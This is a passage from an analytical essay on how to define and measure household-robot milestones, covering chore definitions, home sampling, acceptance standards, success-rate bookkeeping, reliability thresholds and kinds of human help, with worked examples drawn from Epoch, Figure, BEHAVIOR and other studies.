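| Barnett: up to five times the human duration | A stopwatch settles it | Needs a measured human average |
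| Barnett: independent reviews, testimonials or case studies | Requires evidence from real homes | Testimonials that the maker selects might be enough |
| Barnett: author's discretion | Can reject a pass on a technicality | Traders have to predict the author as well as the robot |
| Metaculus: price under $20,000 | Public and easy to check | No test of finished work |
| Metaculus: cumulative domestic sales | Measures what households buy | Counts idle and remote-controlled robots, and may miss rentals |
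| Metaculus: diaper change, unassisted | One task with a visible result | "Reliably" has no number, and legal caution could delay sales |
| Manifold: five of fifteen tasks, no human in the loop | Excluded NEO within days | Makers can choose the easiest five, at any success rate |
| Brooks: demonstration, expensive product, affordable product | Keeps a video from passing as a product | No prices, and "no earlier than" can't lose by lateness |
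| Grace and colleagues: as well and as fast as a shop assistant | Sets a human standard for quality and speed | "Feasible" depends on what a lab could have done |
| Marcus: competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | The maker can't rehearse in the test kitchen | No menu, time limit or number of kitchens |

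## Specifying the chores, the homes and the finished result

Anyone writing a household milestone could start from Epoch AI's February 2026 report, because Rivière and Denain describe each chore before rating how well robots do it. Barnett's list doesn't specify whether laundry includes ironing, but Epoch's definitions settle most such questions.

| Chore | What the robot must do | What the definition permits or leaves out | Rating in February 2026 |
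|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Fold T-shirts, towels, trousers, sheets, sweaters and the like well enough to satisfy an average person | Up to ten times the human duration; nothing that needs unbuttoning first | Validated in lab |
| Tidy a bedroom | Put loose items where they belong, clear the main walking paths and make a slept-in bed | A slightly uneven bed; advice on where things go; no sweeping or mopping | Validated in lab |
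| Clean a kitchen after a meal | Load and start the dishwasher, clean other items and put them away, and remove visible debris from cooking surfaces | Visibly clean is enough, spotless is not required; ordinary household tools only | Significant limits in lab |

The ratings use Epoch's five-step scale. At the "early research stage", robots have shown only fragments of a task. "Significant limits in lab" means they have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints. A task is "validated in lab" once robots have most of the required abilities in controlled settings and someone could consider using them outside the lab. "Pilot deployment" is real use in a limited area or role, and "production deployment" is commercial use that has proven its economic value and meets the field's safety and quality thresholds.

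The kitchen's lower rating comes mostly from defining the job as three tasks. Figure's humanoid could load dishes, add detergent and start the machine, although it couldn't handle forks and knives. Physical Intelligence's robots wiped counters and cleaned a greasy pan. Rivière and Denain thought the dishwasher and the countertops were each approaching "validated in lab", but no robot did all three tasks. If they had defined kitchen cleaning as wiping the counters, the same robots would have earned a much better rating.

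The laundry definition excludes items that need extra handling before folding, but it is still unclear whether turning an inside-out T-shirt the right way round counts as extra handling. One such shirt took a robot about twenty times as long as a person, which is twice the limit. One judge could fail the robot on that shirt, while another could exclude the shirt.

Newer company results have since surpassed some of the evidence behind these ratings. In July 2026 the robot maker Sunday reported that its ACT-2 model folds laundry with 99.1% success in environments it has never seen, which addresses Epoch's main worry about transfer to new places. humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026) describes the company's new standard, a "solve", as doing a task reliably in unfamiliar homes and not just once. Sunday's rate is higher than the 95% that Physical Intelligence reported for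 T-shirts and shorts, but the two are comparable only if the clothes were similarly hard to fold, since Physical Intelligence's own rate fell to 75% on harder items such as jeans.

Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids resetting a bedroom, including the bed, in under two minutes. The robots in Epoch's evidence were so slow that their makers often sped up the videos, by as much as ten times. Figure's video is a demonstration, so it is good evidence of speed but weak evidence that the robots could tidy a stranger's bedroom. A milestone's definition should also specify whether using two robots is acceptable. Neither result changes the kitchen rating.

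### One chore, a basket or a weighted basket

A single chore is the easiest thing to test, and it is enough for a buyer who only wants the laundry folded, but it is a poor measure of housework. Even laundry involves much more than folding. A reader commenting on *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a 2025 blog post by the roboticist Benjie Holson, broke the job into thirteen steps, from roaming the house for children's socks to emptying the lint screen, with folding as the twelfth.

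A fixed basket covers more, and the simplest kind gives every chore equal weight. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly contest, uses this kind. In 2026 it averaged results over 100 of the 1,000 household activities in BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark set in simulated homes. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists one system's results chore by chore, with ten attempts at each. The system fully succeeded seven times at cooking a brisket, cooking a frozen pie and spraying fruit trees, twice at tidying a bathroom, and never at canning food or cleaning a patio. A basket of the first three chores gives 70% and a basket of the other three gives about 7%, so the writer has to fix the basket before anyone knows the results.

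Equal weights are also hard to defend when people spend far more time on some chores than others. Official time-use surveys can supply weights based on that time. In the American Time Use Survey, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has run every year since 2003, respondents account for their day minute by minute. If *h* is the time people spend on a chore and *p* is the robot's pass rate at it, the weighted score is the sum of *h* × *p* over all chores, divided by the sum of *h*. The minutes and pass rates below are invented to show the arithmetic, and a real milestone would take the minutes from the survey's tables for a named year.

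| Chore | Minutes a day | Weight | Pass rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 20 | 50% | 40% | 20 points |
| Tidy the bedroom | 12 | 30% | 80% | 24 points |
| Fold the laundry | 8 | 20% | 95% | 19 points |
| Total | 40 | 100% | | 63% |

With equal weights, the same robot would score about 72%. The weights also change how much each improvement raises the score. With the unequal weights, raising folding from 95% to 99% adds less than one point, while raising kitchen cleaning from 40% to 60% adds ten.

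The writer has to choose between averaging the time spent on a chore over the whole population and averaging it only over the people who do that chore on a given day. *Why Automate This?* (Ray, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with golf. Americans average about 0.02 hours of golf a day, but those who play on a given day average 2.97 hours. For household work, averaging only over the people who do a chore that day would give a rare, lengthy job like shampooing a carpet more weight than washing up. A claim about how much of a country's housework robots can do should therefore use the whole-population average.

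The survey's categories are also coarser than the chores in a robot test. The survey lists "interior cleaning", for example, while BEHAVIOR-1K lists "changing sheets", so Ray and colleagues had to match the two lists by hand. A milestone writer would have to do the same and publish how each category's weight was divided among chores. If a robot that only folds clothes received the full weight of "laundry", it would get credit for washing and drying too.

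Time might be the wrong weight for forecasting what people will buy. Ray and colleagues compared the time survey with ratings from 1,949 people, who scored household activities by how much they wanted a robot to do them. The time spent on an activity did not predict how much people wanted to automate it. People most wanted to hand over activities that made them less happy or caused them pain, and scrubbing bathroom fixtures was near the top. Survey ratings are therefore probably a better weight for forecasts about demand, though hours are still a good weight for forecasts about labour.

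A weighted average, like Barnett's 5% failure cap, can hide poor performance on one chore. Setting a minimum score for each chore prevents this. For example, the milestone could require an overall score of 80% with no chore below 60%.

### Drawing the homes

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a yearly review of the field, reported success rates of 89.4% on RLBench and 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K, both of which are simulations. In RLBench a robot arm does short tasks at a table, while in BEHAVIOR-1K a robot has to move through whole houses and finish long jobs. Ticong's headline about an 88% failure rate comes from the lower figure, which matches the full-success rate of the team that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge. The headline therefore refers to fifty simulated chores in three simulated houses.

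It is also badly out of date. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that the winner of the 2026 challenge fully completed 48.2% of its attempts, even though the organisers had doubled the number of chores, gone from three houses to seven and tightened the time limit. Easier new chores don't explain the improvement, because He and colleagues' own system, which came second, succeeded 38.1% of the time on the public test cases for the fifty 2025 chores, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner.

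For *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a simulation of a room in a real home and tested robot systems in both. The systems performed worse in the real home, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. A simulation can therefore help a buyer choose between two robots, but it can't show that either reaches 90% in a real home. The benchmark's 50 layouts also all started from that one home. Changing the floor plan and furniture adds variety, but probably less than using 50 different families' homes would.

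Moving to a different home can greatly lower an AI model's success rate, even in simulation. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put AI models in charge of a robot and a home's connected devices, such as smoke alarms and cameras. Most of the experiments used one hand-designed house, but Google's Gemma 4 31B was also tested in ten further homes based on real apartment plans. It passed 73 of 174 combinations of home and task, or 42.0%. If it had done as well on the same tasks as it did in the main house, it would have passed 105, or 60.3%.

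Only two of HomeLoop's twenty tasks are chores, and Gemma failed both in every home, so the drop came from other tasks, such as handling alarms and fetching things. When a resident's cooking set off a smoke alarm in the main house, Gemma left the stove on, but it switched the stove off in seven of the eight new homes where it faced the same situation. A kitchen-cleaning robot could lose more or fewer than 18 points in new homes, and testing it in one kitchen would not show how many.

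HomeLoop also shows how much exclusions matter. Ten homes and twenty tasks make 200 combinations. Nine were unsuitable, for reasons such as a missing object or a place the robot couldn't reach. ElMallah and colleagues dropped 17 more because a scripted agent with full knowledge of the simulation couldn't complete them. That is reasonable in a study of Gemma's judgement, but a householder whose robot can't reach the laundry basket would call it a failure. Counting all 26 as failures lowers the pass rate from 42.0% to 36.5%. The ten homes were also unusually suitable, with about 19 usable tasks each, compared with a median of 15 in the full collection.

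For a milestone about real homes, the writer should first name the population, such as all occupied homes in one city. The tester then draws addresses at random, so that the maker cannot influence which homes are chosen. A small random sample can still miss an important feature by chance. If one home in ten has a steep internal staircase, a random sample of 20 homes has a 12% chance of including none (0.9²⁰). To prevent this, the tester can use stratified sampling, which means dividing the list into groups, such as homes with and without steep stairs, and drawing from each in proportion to its size.

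Address lists don't record everything that makes a home hard for a robot, so the tester needs a short questionnaire before the final draw:

- **Stairs:** ask whether the chore involves more than one level, and count single steps as well as full flights.
- **Pets:** record the kind and number, and leave them free to roam if they normally do.
- **Clutter:** ask households not to tidy for the visit, then photograph the rooms and count the loose items on the floor before the robot starts.
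- **Appliances:** note the make and model of each one the robot must use, and cap the share of homes with the same model.

HomeLoop used a rule somewhat like the cap on appliances when selecting floor plans: no single site could dominate, and each new plan had to differ as much as possible from those already chosen. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it over-represents odd apartments, so the average result would be a poor estimate for ordinary ones. A tester who deliberately adds difficult homes should weight them down to their real share when averaging.

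The state of the home on the day also matters. Rivière and Denain suspect that a new kitchen may be easier for a robot than a familiar one with dried-on food or a nearly full dishwasher. Holson told Scientific American that a robot that had just succeeded might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. The tester should therefore choose the day and hour of the visit at random too, within limits the household can live with. Repeat visits to one home help test these variations, though they add less information than visits to new homes.

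Some exclusions are unavoidable, because no company will send a robot into a home with a gas leak, but the published result should list them. Suppose a maker refuses homes with stairs, which are 30% of the total, and homes with pets, which are 40%. If the two features are independent, 42% of homes remain. If the robot passes in 90% of those, the maker can claim "90% in homes without stairs or pets". Counting the excluded homes as failures, the pass rate across all homes is about 38%.

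### A finish that two inspectors can agree on

Holson set fifteen events, three in each of five categories, and used footnotes to give finish standards for several of them. An inside-out T-shirt must end up right side out and "tolerably folded", the peanut butter jar must start and end closed, and the window needs three good sprays and no ugly streaks. Entrants had to send an uncut, real-speed video of a robot working by itself and taking no more than ten times as long as Holson had.

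Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that its robot completed gold-medal tasks in three categories and silver-medal tasks in the other two, and Scientific American counts 11 of the 15 events as complete. The exact starting conditions mattered. Holson wanted to drop a keyring into the robot's gripper, but the robot picked its key up from a table, and Holson later listed the original version as unclaimed. The robot also peeled an orange with a metal tool, but Physical Intelligence did not count this because the rules forbid tools. Robots of this design could not hang up the dress shirt because their grippers were too wide for the sleeve.

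One good video was enough for a medal. The robots' average success rate was 52%, while their average "task progress" was 72%. The difference comes from partly finished attempts, which a person would have had to complete. BEHAVIOR uses the same two measures: an attempt fully succeeds only if it meets every goal condition, and otherwise scores the fraction it met (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*). In the bathroom-tidying results, two of ten attempts fully succeeded, and the average partial score was 0.70. The eight failures therefore met about 63% of the goal conditions on average. Engineers can learn a lot from partial scores, but a milestone should require every condition, because a customer still has to deal with whatever the robot left undone.

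The conditions also have to describe the result, not the activity. Several of Holson's readers complained that robots could pass the cleaning events by waving a sponge around. For the second round, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson asked robots to clean up a large ketchup spill and leave "no ketchup residue on the counter". Two inspectors might still disagree about a faint pink film, but they would probably agree after wiping the counter with a white paper towel.

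A finished-looking kitchen can also conceal a bad visit. HomeLoop handles this by checking some conditions at the end of an attempt and others throughout. The stove must be off at the end, for example, but the pan must *never* have caught fire. ElMallah and colleagues also cite IS-Bench, an earlier test of household safety in which the model GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. An acceptance standard for Epoch's kitchen chore could combine both kinds of condition:

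| Part | Rule | How the inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes | All dirty dishes that fit are in the dishwasher, and it is running | Compare with the "before" photographs |
| Other items | Each is clean and in the cupboard or drawer the householder named | Use the householder's list |
| Surfaces | No crumbs or residue on the worktop or hob | Wipe five marked spots with a white paper towel |
| Time | No more than five times the average of three paid cleaners on the same job | Stopwatch, from the robot's start to its last movement |
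| Damage | At most one breakage, costing under $10 to replace, and no lasting marks or leaks | Compare photographs, and ask the householder again after 24 hours |
| Safety | The robot never injures a person or pet, starts a fire or leaves a burner on | Full video of the visit; any breach fails it |

The exact numbers are debatable, and a buyer with antique china would want a stricter damage rule. Some human cleaners would probably also fail a standard that banned all breakages. But a robot that broke one $10 glass a week would do $520 of damage a year, so the standard also needs a cap on total damage across all visits. Using replacement prices means inspectors don't have to judge sentimental value.

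A time limit set as a multiple of human time depends on how the human time was measured. Epoch and Holson both allow ten times a person's time, while BEHAVIOR allowed only 1.5 times in 2026. BEHAVIOR's limit is probably less strict than those numbers suggest, because its human average comes from people steering the simulated robot by remote control, which is likely to be slower than doing the job by hand. The limit also counts steps in the simulation, which pauses while the model computes. He and colleagues describe a system in which GPT-6 Astra controls the robot and completes 37% of the BEHAVIOR chores within the official limit, although preparation and execution together took more than 400 minutes of real time per chore. A household milestone should use an ordinary stopwatch, because a real kitchen can't be paused.

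The writer can test whether two inspectors apply the standard alike before any robot is involved. Paid cleaners clean a set of kitchens, some well and some badly, and both inspectors judge every kitchen without discussing it. The share of verdicts that match can be misleading, because some will match by chance. Suppose each inspector passes 90 kitchens out of 100 and they give the same verdict on 90. If they had handed out the same number of passes at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is too low for a test whose result depends on a few failures. The inspectors should go through the kitchens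 they disagreed about, rewrite the rules that caused the disagreements and try again on a fresh set.

The same exercise gives a human baseline. If experienced cleaners fail a third of the time, the standard is stricter than what people already pay for. It also helps if the inspectors don't know whether a person or a robot did the work, at least for the parts they judge after the visit.

All of this has to happen before the trial. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) followed that order for two cleaning robots and a library assistant in public places. Each robot's deployers proposed measures for it, and a panel of specialists in robotics, safety, human interaction and economics agreed on the pass and fail criteria in advance. The paper concluded that different uses need different measures, but that safety should be mandatory in all of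 them. It also found that industrial safety tests tend to assume healthy adults who know the risks. That assumption is poorly suited to a park, and even less suited to a home with a toddler.

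## Counting completed jobs and first-visit success

An inspector can use an acceptance standard to pass or fail one kitchen. A forecast requires a success rate over many kitchens, and the robot's maker and a critic can calculate very different rates from the same visits.

Two rates are useful for household robots. A visit is one booked job in one home, from the robot's start to the customer's acceptance or refusal. The autonomous completion rate is the share of started visits that meet the acceptance standard with no human intervention. The first-visit success rate is the share of first jobs in unseen homes that customers accept without a return visit or redo. Its denominator is all such first jobs that the maker was supposed to do.

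First-visit success and autonomous completion can differ completely. First-visit success ignores human help, so a robot that a remote operator steers from start to finish can have 100% first-visit success and 0% autonomous completion. A robot that has spent a year in one family's kitchen can have 100% autonomous completion that year without visiting a new home, which leaves no first visits to measure.

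### Which visits go into the fraction

In a hypothetical trial, 100 households that a robot maker has never visited ask for a kitchen cleaning. The maker declines 10 because of stairs, which its published exclusions allow. Four households cancel in advance, and the maker cancels two more visits because the robot broke down, so 84 visits start. The robot finishes 60 jobs alone and 12 with remote help, and fails the other 12. By the next day, three customers have found faults that everyone had missed, two of them in jobs the robot did alone. Return visits later fix six of the 12 failures.

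The maker could advertise 93%, because 78 of the 84 customers had accepted the job by the end. A critic could say 58%, because only 58 of the 100 households that asked got a faultless job from a robot working alone. Both have the arithmetic right, so the writer has to settle the doubtful cases before the trial:

| Case | Autonomous completion | First-visit success |
|---|---|---|
| Maker refuses a home under its published exclusions | Leave out | Leave out, but publish the number |
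| Maker refuses any other home | Leave out, since no visit started | Failure |
| Household cancels before the start | Leave out | Leave out |
| Maker cancels or the robot doesn't turn up | Leave out | Failure |
| Anyone stops the visit midway | Failure | Failure |
| Robot leaves part of the job undone | Failure | Failure |
| Robot causes more damage than the standard allows | Failure | Failure |
| Robot makes a mistake and corrects it within the time limit | Success | Success |
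| Customer needs a redo or a return visit | Failure; a return visit counts as a new visit | Failure |
| Customer reports a fault within 24 hours | Failure | Failure |

Under these rules, the invented robot has an autonomous completion rate of 69% (58 out of 84) and a first-visit success rate of 80% (69 out of 86).

The rule on visits that stop midway is harsh on the maker when a resident sends the robot away because a relative has fallen ill. But if the maker could exclude visits that ended for reasons unrelated to the robot, it would have a strong incentive to blame failures on such reasons. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients in a drug trial stop taking their pills, and they usually keep those patients in the results. A few unlucky visits will slightly lower the robot's rate, as they would a human cleaner's.

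The report needs a clear line between first and second attempts, which could be the moment the robot signals that it has finished. Before that signal, the robot can try to pick up a fork twenty times if the time limit allows. Any work after it counts as a redo. Without this line, a robot could repeatedly signal that the kitchen was clean, fix whatever the customer pointed out, and still have the job counted as a first-attempt success.

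Some faults don't show until after the robot leaves. If it has started the dishwasher, nobody can see whether the glasses are clean until the cycle ends. Twenty-four hours is probably long enough to find them in a kitchen, but a week would be better for laundry, since people may not notice a missing sock until they want to wear it.

### The repair technician's measure

First-visit success is adapted from the first-time fix rate, the share of repair jobs that a technician resolves on the first visit. Companies use this rate to manage the technicians who repair boilers, photocopiers and broadband lines. A second trip costs the company about as much as the first, and the customer has to wait longer for the repair. Companies differ on how long a repair must last to count, so their rates are hard to compare. Rates for household robots will be hard to compare for the same reason unless the definition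 specifies how long customers have to report faults.

A technician often has to come back because of a missing part or missing information about the appliance. A robot is more likely to lack information than a part. For example, it may not know how a particular dishwasher's door latches or which drawer sticks. It can't have learned these things in advance in an unseen home, so its first visit tests whether skills from other homes transfer to the new one.

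An average over repeat visits can hide a robot's failure in new homes. Suppose a robot tries to clean the same kitchen every week for a year, fails the first eight times and then succeeds on 42 of the other 44 visits. Its average for the year is 81%. A second robot that fails ten times at random has the same average, but it would usually succeed on its first visit, which the first robot never would. The first robot's maker could also raise its average by refusing new customers, without improving the robot. Long set-up periods are realistic. The factory humanoid AIR, for example, typically needs about a month of human control before it can do a new job itself.

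Someone who books a single clean needs the first visit to succeed, but someone who buys a robot for five years may reasonably accept eight bad weeks. The tester should therefore also publish success by visit number for buyers, for example on the first, fifth and twentieth visits.

### Figure's thirty rented homes

The largest published test close to this measure is Figure's evaluation of Helix 2.5, the AI model that controls its humanoid. Figure's chief executive announced on 17 September 2026 that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was using the robot to do household tasks there without any new training (Adcock, 2026).

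Figure collected no data in these homes beforehand, and the toys, towels and bedding were also new to the robot. But it had practised the three chores elsewhere. According to a Korean account of the test, PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), Figure trained a separate version of the model for each chore and kept each version unchanged across all 30 homes. Figure's term "zero-shot" for the result therefore refers to the homes and objects, not the chores.

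Figure compared two sets of robots that had the same task training. One set had also learned from Index, Figure's large collection of video of people doing everyday activities. According to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, people record the video with a phone app and wearable cameras. The scoring rules below come from PyTorchKR and from Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026).

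| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold towels | All four folded, with corners within an inch of each other, and in the basket; three minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket; one minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in the top third of the bed, duvet smooth; one minute per pillow and per side | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
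| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's own text gives 9% for the robots without Index, but as PyTorchKR points out, the counts in its chart work out at 8.3%.

Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance, gave no credit for partly finished jobs, and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. It also ran the evaluation blind, which presumably means the graders did not know which version of the model they were watching. It is less clear how Figure treated help unrelated to safety. In the demonstration video, a person hands the robot the basket, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

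The robot had 140 trials per chore across 30 homes, so it must have attempted each chore four or five times in a typical home, and most trials were not first visits. The models did not learn from one trial to the next, so the fifth attempt should have been about as hard as the first, and 56% is a fair estimate of how often the robot succeeds on its first try at one of these chores. The repetition affects the margin of error more than it affects this estimate.

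The 56% is still not a first-visit success rate. Nobody booked the jobs or decided whether to accept the results. Figure chose the homes, and people scattered the toys and rumpled the beds for the test, so real families' mess might be easier or harder. The 56% is also an average over single chores. If the chores succeed or fail independently, a household that wanted all three would get all three about 17% of the time (0.62 × 0.40 × 0.67).

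The result is impressive evidence of transfer, though. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, needed data from each home before working there. Infobae reports that Helix 2.5 matched an earlier Helix 02 system's success rate on the same task with half as much task data, in homes that were new to it. Figure stresses that general-purpose humanoids remain unsolved, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*.

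Physical Intelligence has also tested robots in new homes, but its published results measure different things. For its π0.5 model, it reports both a success rate and a "follow rate", which is how often the robot does what the instruction asked. In situations unlike its training data, π0.5 had a follow rate of 94%. This can't be compared with Figure's 56%, because a robot that reaches for the right cup and drops it has followed the instruction but hasn't done the job. Rivière and Denain say π0.5 can tidy bedrooms in unseen homes but often did not succeed on the first try. They also report that its successor, π0.6, can fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The newer π0.7 can follow instructions for multi-stage tasks with kitchen appliances in unseen places.

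Physical Intelligence also retrained π0.5 without the data that stationary robots collected in many other homes. The follow rate in unfamiliar situations fell from 94% to 33%, and the success rate in familiar ones fell from 83% to 57%. Both companies have therefore found that robots do much better when trained on broad experience from other robots or from people.

### Why long jobs fail

Figure's robot did worst with the toys, probably because there were more of them. Picking up a toy is probably easier than folding a towel, but a job with *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ* if each step succeeds independently with probability *p*. A 40% chance of collecting all 14 toys corresponds to about 94% per toy, while a 62% chance of folding all four towels corresponds to about 89% per towel. The robot may therefore have been more reliable with each toy than with each towel.

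The acceptance standard therefore has to specify the number of items. On the same assumptions, the robot would clear a room with seven toys about 63% of the time, so the maker could score much better by putting fewer toys on the floor.

Pyo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, offer some evidence about how many steps people's requests involve. They asked people what they would want a capable home robot to do with their appliances, and kept 1,443 requests from 108 people. They then chose 40 tasks that a robot could attempt in a simulated home, each with at least one physical step, such as loading dishes. When human operators steered the simulated robot through these tasks, the demonstrations averaged 9.9 subtasks and ranged from 3 to 25. That average covers only the 40 chosen tasks, but about 30% of the requests needed at least six skills.

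| Success on each subtask | 3 subtasks | 9.9 subtasks | 25 subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 7% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 28% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 78% |

To complete 90% of jobs with 9.9 subtasks, a robot would need to succeed at about 98.9% of the subtasks. Going from 95% to 98.9% means cutting errors by almost four-fifths.

Real subtasks aren't equally hard. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time at nine steps and 50% of the time at a tenth will finish about 46% of its jobs, and perfecting the nine good steps would raise that only to 50%. In a more extreme case, Pyo and colleagues tested π0.5 and another robot model, each in three configurations, and none of the six completed any of the 120 test runs. Working alone, π0.5 completed 38% of the navigation steps and about 13% of the pick-ups, but it never put an object down where it belonged, which shows how one hopeless step can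 reduce a whole-job score to zero. These models had only 5.7 hours of demonstrations on a cheap simulated robot, so their failure is weak evidence about the best home robots.

Better physical skills alone would not be enough. When Pyo and colleagues simulated a robot body that carried out every physical step perfectly, the best planning model completed an average of only 57.3% of its plan.

Robots also make long jobs look easy on video. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) describes a four-minute video in which Helix 02 unloads and reloads a dishwasher in 61 separate actions. If each action had succeeded independently 95% of the time, with no recovery from errors, the robot would have completed the sequence about once in 23 attempts, which is often enough to film one success.

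### When a robot can try again

The formula treats every failed step as the end of the job, which is often wrong. 智东西 reports that in one of Figure's videos, the robot missed the last object on the floor, changed its angle and tried again. Infobae mentions larger corrections, such as walking around a bed to fix a badly made fold.

Retries can greatly increase a robot's chance of finishing a job. Suppose a robot succeeds at each subtask 95% of the time, notices and can repair 80% of its failures, and gets one more try at those with the same 95% chance. Its success rate per subtask rises to 98.8% (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95). For a job with 9.9 subtasks, the chance of finishing rises from 60% to about 89%. A maker could therefore get close to 90% by teaching the robot to notice its mistakes, without making its hands more precise.

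To recover from an error, the robot has to notice it, the error has to be reversible, and the second try has to be different enough to work. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* illustrates the first and third requirements with a robot that misses a cup because the handle hides the place it should grip. The robot checks the camera, looks from another side and chooses a different grasp. Repeating the original command would probably have failed again. If the robot smashes a glass, it can't undo the error even if it notices it.

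The time limit also determines how much time a robot has to recover from mistakes. Pyo and colleagues stopped each run after 1.2 times the average length of a human demonstration, which left little room for second tries. Figure's limit of three minutes per towel left more room, since the robot in its video folded four towels in a little over five minutes.

Failures may also be correlated. If a robot fails every subtask in one home out of 20, perhaps because the lighting is poor, and none in the other 19, it completes 95% of subtasks and 95% of whole jobs. If failures were independent, the same subtask rate would mean completing only 60% of whole jobs. An outsider therefore can't reliably convert a maker's subtask rate into a job rate, so a milestone should count whole jobs.

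### How high to set the threshold

Proposals for how reliable a home robot must be range from about 90% to 99.999%. Rivière and Denain think a robot that folds laundry and cleans with more than 90% reliability would open a large consumer market even at about $20,000. Matthew Barnett's Manifold question requires at least 95% success. Corso (2026), in *Beyond the CES hype*, argues that home robots must work safely and efficiently 99.999% of the time because a single mistake, such as leaving a burner on or missing a pill, could be catastrophic.

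If a household gives its robot five chores a day, a 90% success rate means one failure every two days on average, and 99.999% means one about every 55 years. Helix 2.5's 56% is well below all three thresholds, while Sunday's 99.1% for folding laundry passes the first two.

Kyle Vogt, who co-founded the self-driving car company Cruise and now runs a home robot company, thinks the lower end is enough. In Cheeky Pint's *The Bot Company founder and CEO Kyle Vogt on home robots*, he describes a prototype that picked up 48 of the 49 toys on a floor in half an hour. He thought of this as "one 9 of reliability", but everyone watching wanted to buy the robot. He says self-driving cars needed five or six nines, and that each extra nine takes perhaps ten times as much engineering work. Asplund, in *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*, summarises the difference in stakes as a toy left on the floor compared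 with a death.

Vogt's prototype left a toy behind, so it failed by Figure's rules even though it scored 98% by share of toys. Whole-job scoring is still the better basis for a milestone about replacing a cleaner, but it can make a robot that people would happily buy look useless. The milestone's writer could address this by setting an acceptance standard before the test that allows one stray toy.

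Vogt and Corso disagree less than it seems from their numbers, because they have different failures in mind. If a successful visit is worth *b* to the customer and a failed one costs *c*, the robot is worth using when its success rate is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). If picking up a stray toy is worth $30 and failing to do so costs $1, the robot is worth using above about 3%. With the same $30 benefit, the threshold rises to 90% if a failure costs $270, and to 95% if it costs $570. Corso's 99.999% corresponds to a failure that costs about $3 million, which is a reasonable order of magnitude for a house fire or a death but far too high for a stray toy.

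The calculation leaves out the time people spend checking the robot's work. That time reduces the benefit even when the robot succeeds. Vogt recognises this and warns that a robot mustn't create more work than it saves. He says his company won't start with dishes or laundry, because people are particular about them and mistakes are expensive. His argument for a low threshold is therefore strongest for toys, and he doesn't extend it to the kitchen.

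A milestone for kitchen cleaning needs separate thresholds for first-visit success and serious accidents. For first-visit success, 90% is a sensible main threshold. If paid cleaners pass the same acceptance standard only 88% of the time, a robot at 90% is already doing better than the service it would replace. The limit on serious accidents, such as fires, floods and injuries, should be much stricter, and testing it will require records from far more visits than an ordinary trial can provide.

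Some evidence suggests that ordinary people can use such figures sensibly. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited 112 people online and showed them real results for 16 simple tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the fridge. Participants trusted the robot more when its success rate was higher, much as experts would expect. They also highly valued descriptions of how the robot fails, which developers publish less often. Both success rates and failure descriptions helped participants feel they had enough information, but success rates helped more.

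The study doesn't show what success rate would persuade someone to buy a robot, since the participants watched short clips and had nothing at stake. But it is a good reason to publish the types of failure beside the rate. A customer would view "90 of 100 kitchens accepted on the first visit" differently if the other ten visits ended with a gas burner left on rather than a dirty pan.

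## Counting human help

A robot can score 100% on first-visit success while a person in another city controls its arms, so a milestone also needs a measure of human help. Robot makers have begun to publish figures for this. The Californian company Sunday announced in December 2026 that its home robot, Memo, had worked without remote control for 99.8% of the time it spent folding laundry in people's homes. Memo may have finished nearly every job alone, but this percentage can't establish that.

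### Six ways to help a robot

The table sorts help by what the person does. Its last column shows which kinds count as interventions, meaning help the robot needed to continue or finish safely.

| Kind of help | What the person does | Example in a kitchen | Is it an intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous teleoperation | Controls the robot's movements for the whole job | An operator in a headset loads every plate | Yes, and it lasts the whole visit |
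| Remote takeover | Controls the movements for a while, then hands back | An operator frees a gripper from the dishwasher rack | Yes |
| Remote advice | Answers a question or picks an option, while the robot does the moving | A worker confirms that the grey lump in the sink is a sponge | Yes |
| Supervision | Watches, and can stop the robot | One person watches ten kitchens on a screen | Only if the person acts |
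| On-site rescue | Goes to the robot and fixes the problem by hand | A technician stands a fallen robot up again | Yes |
| Customer's help | Does part of the job, or gets the robot moving again | The householder picks up a fork that the robot dropped | Yes, but stating a preference is not |

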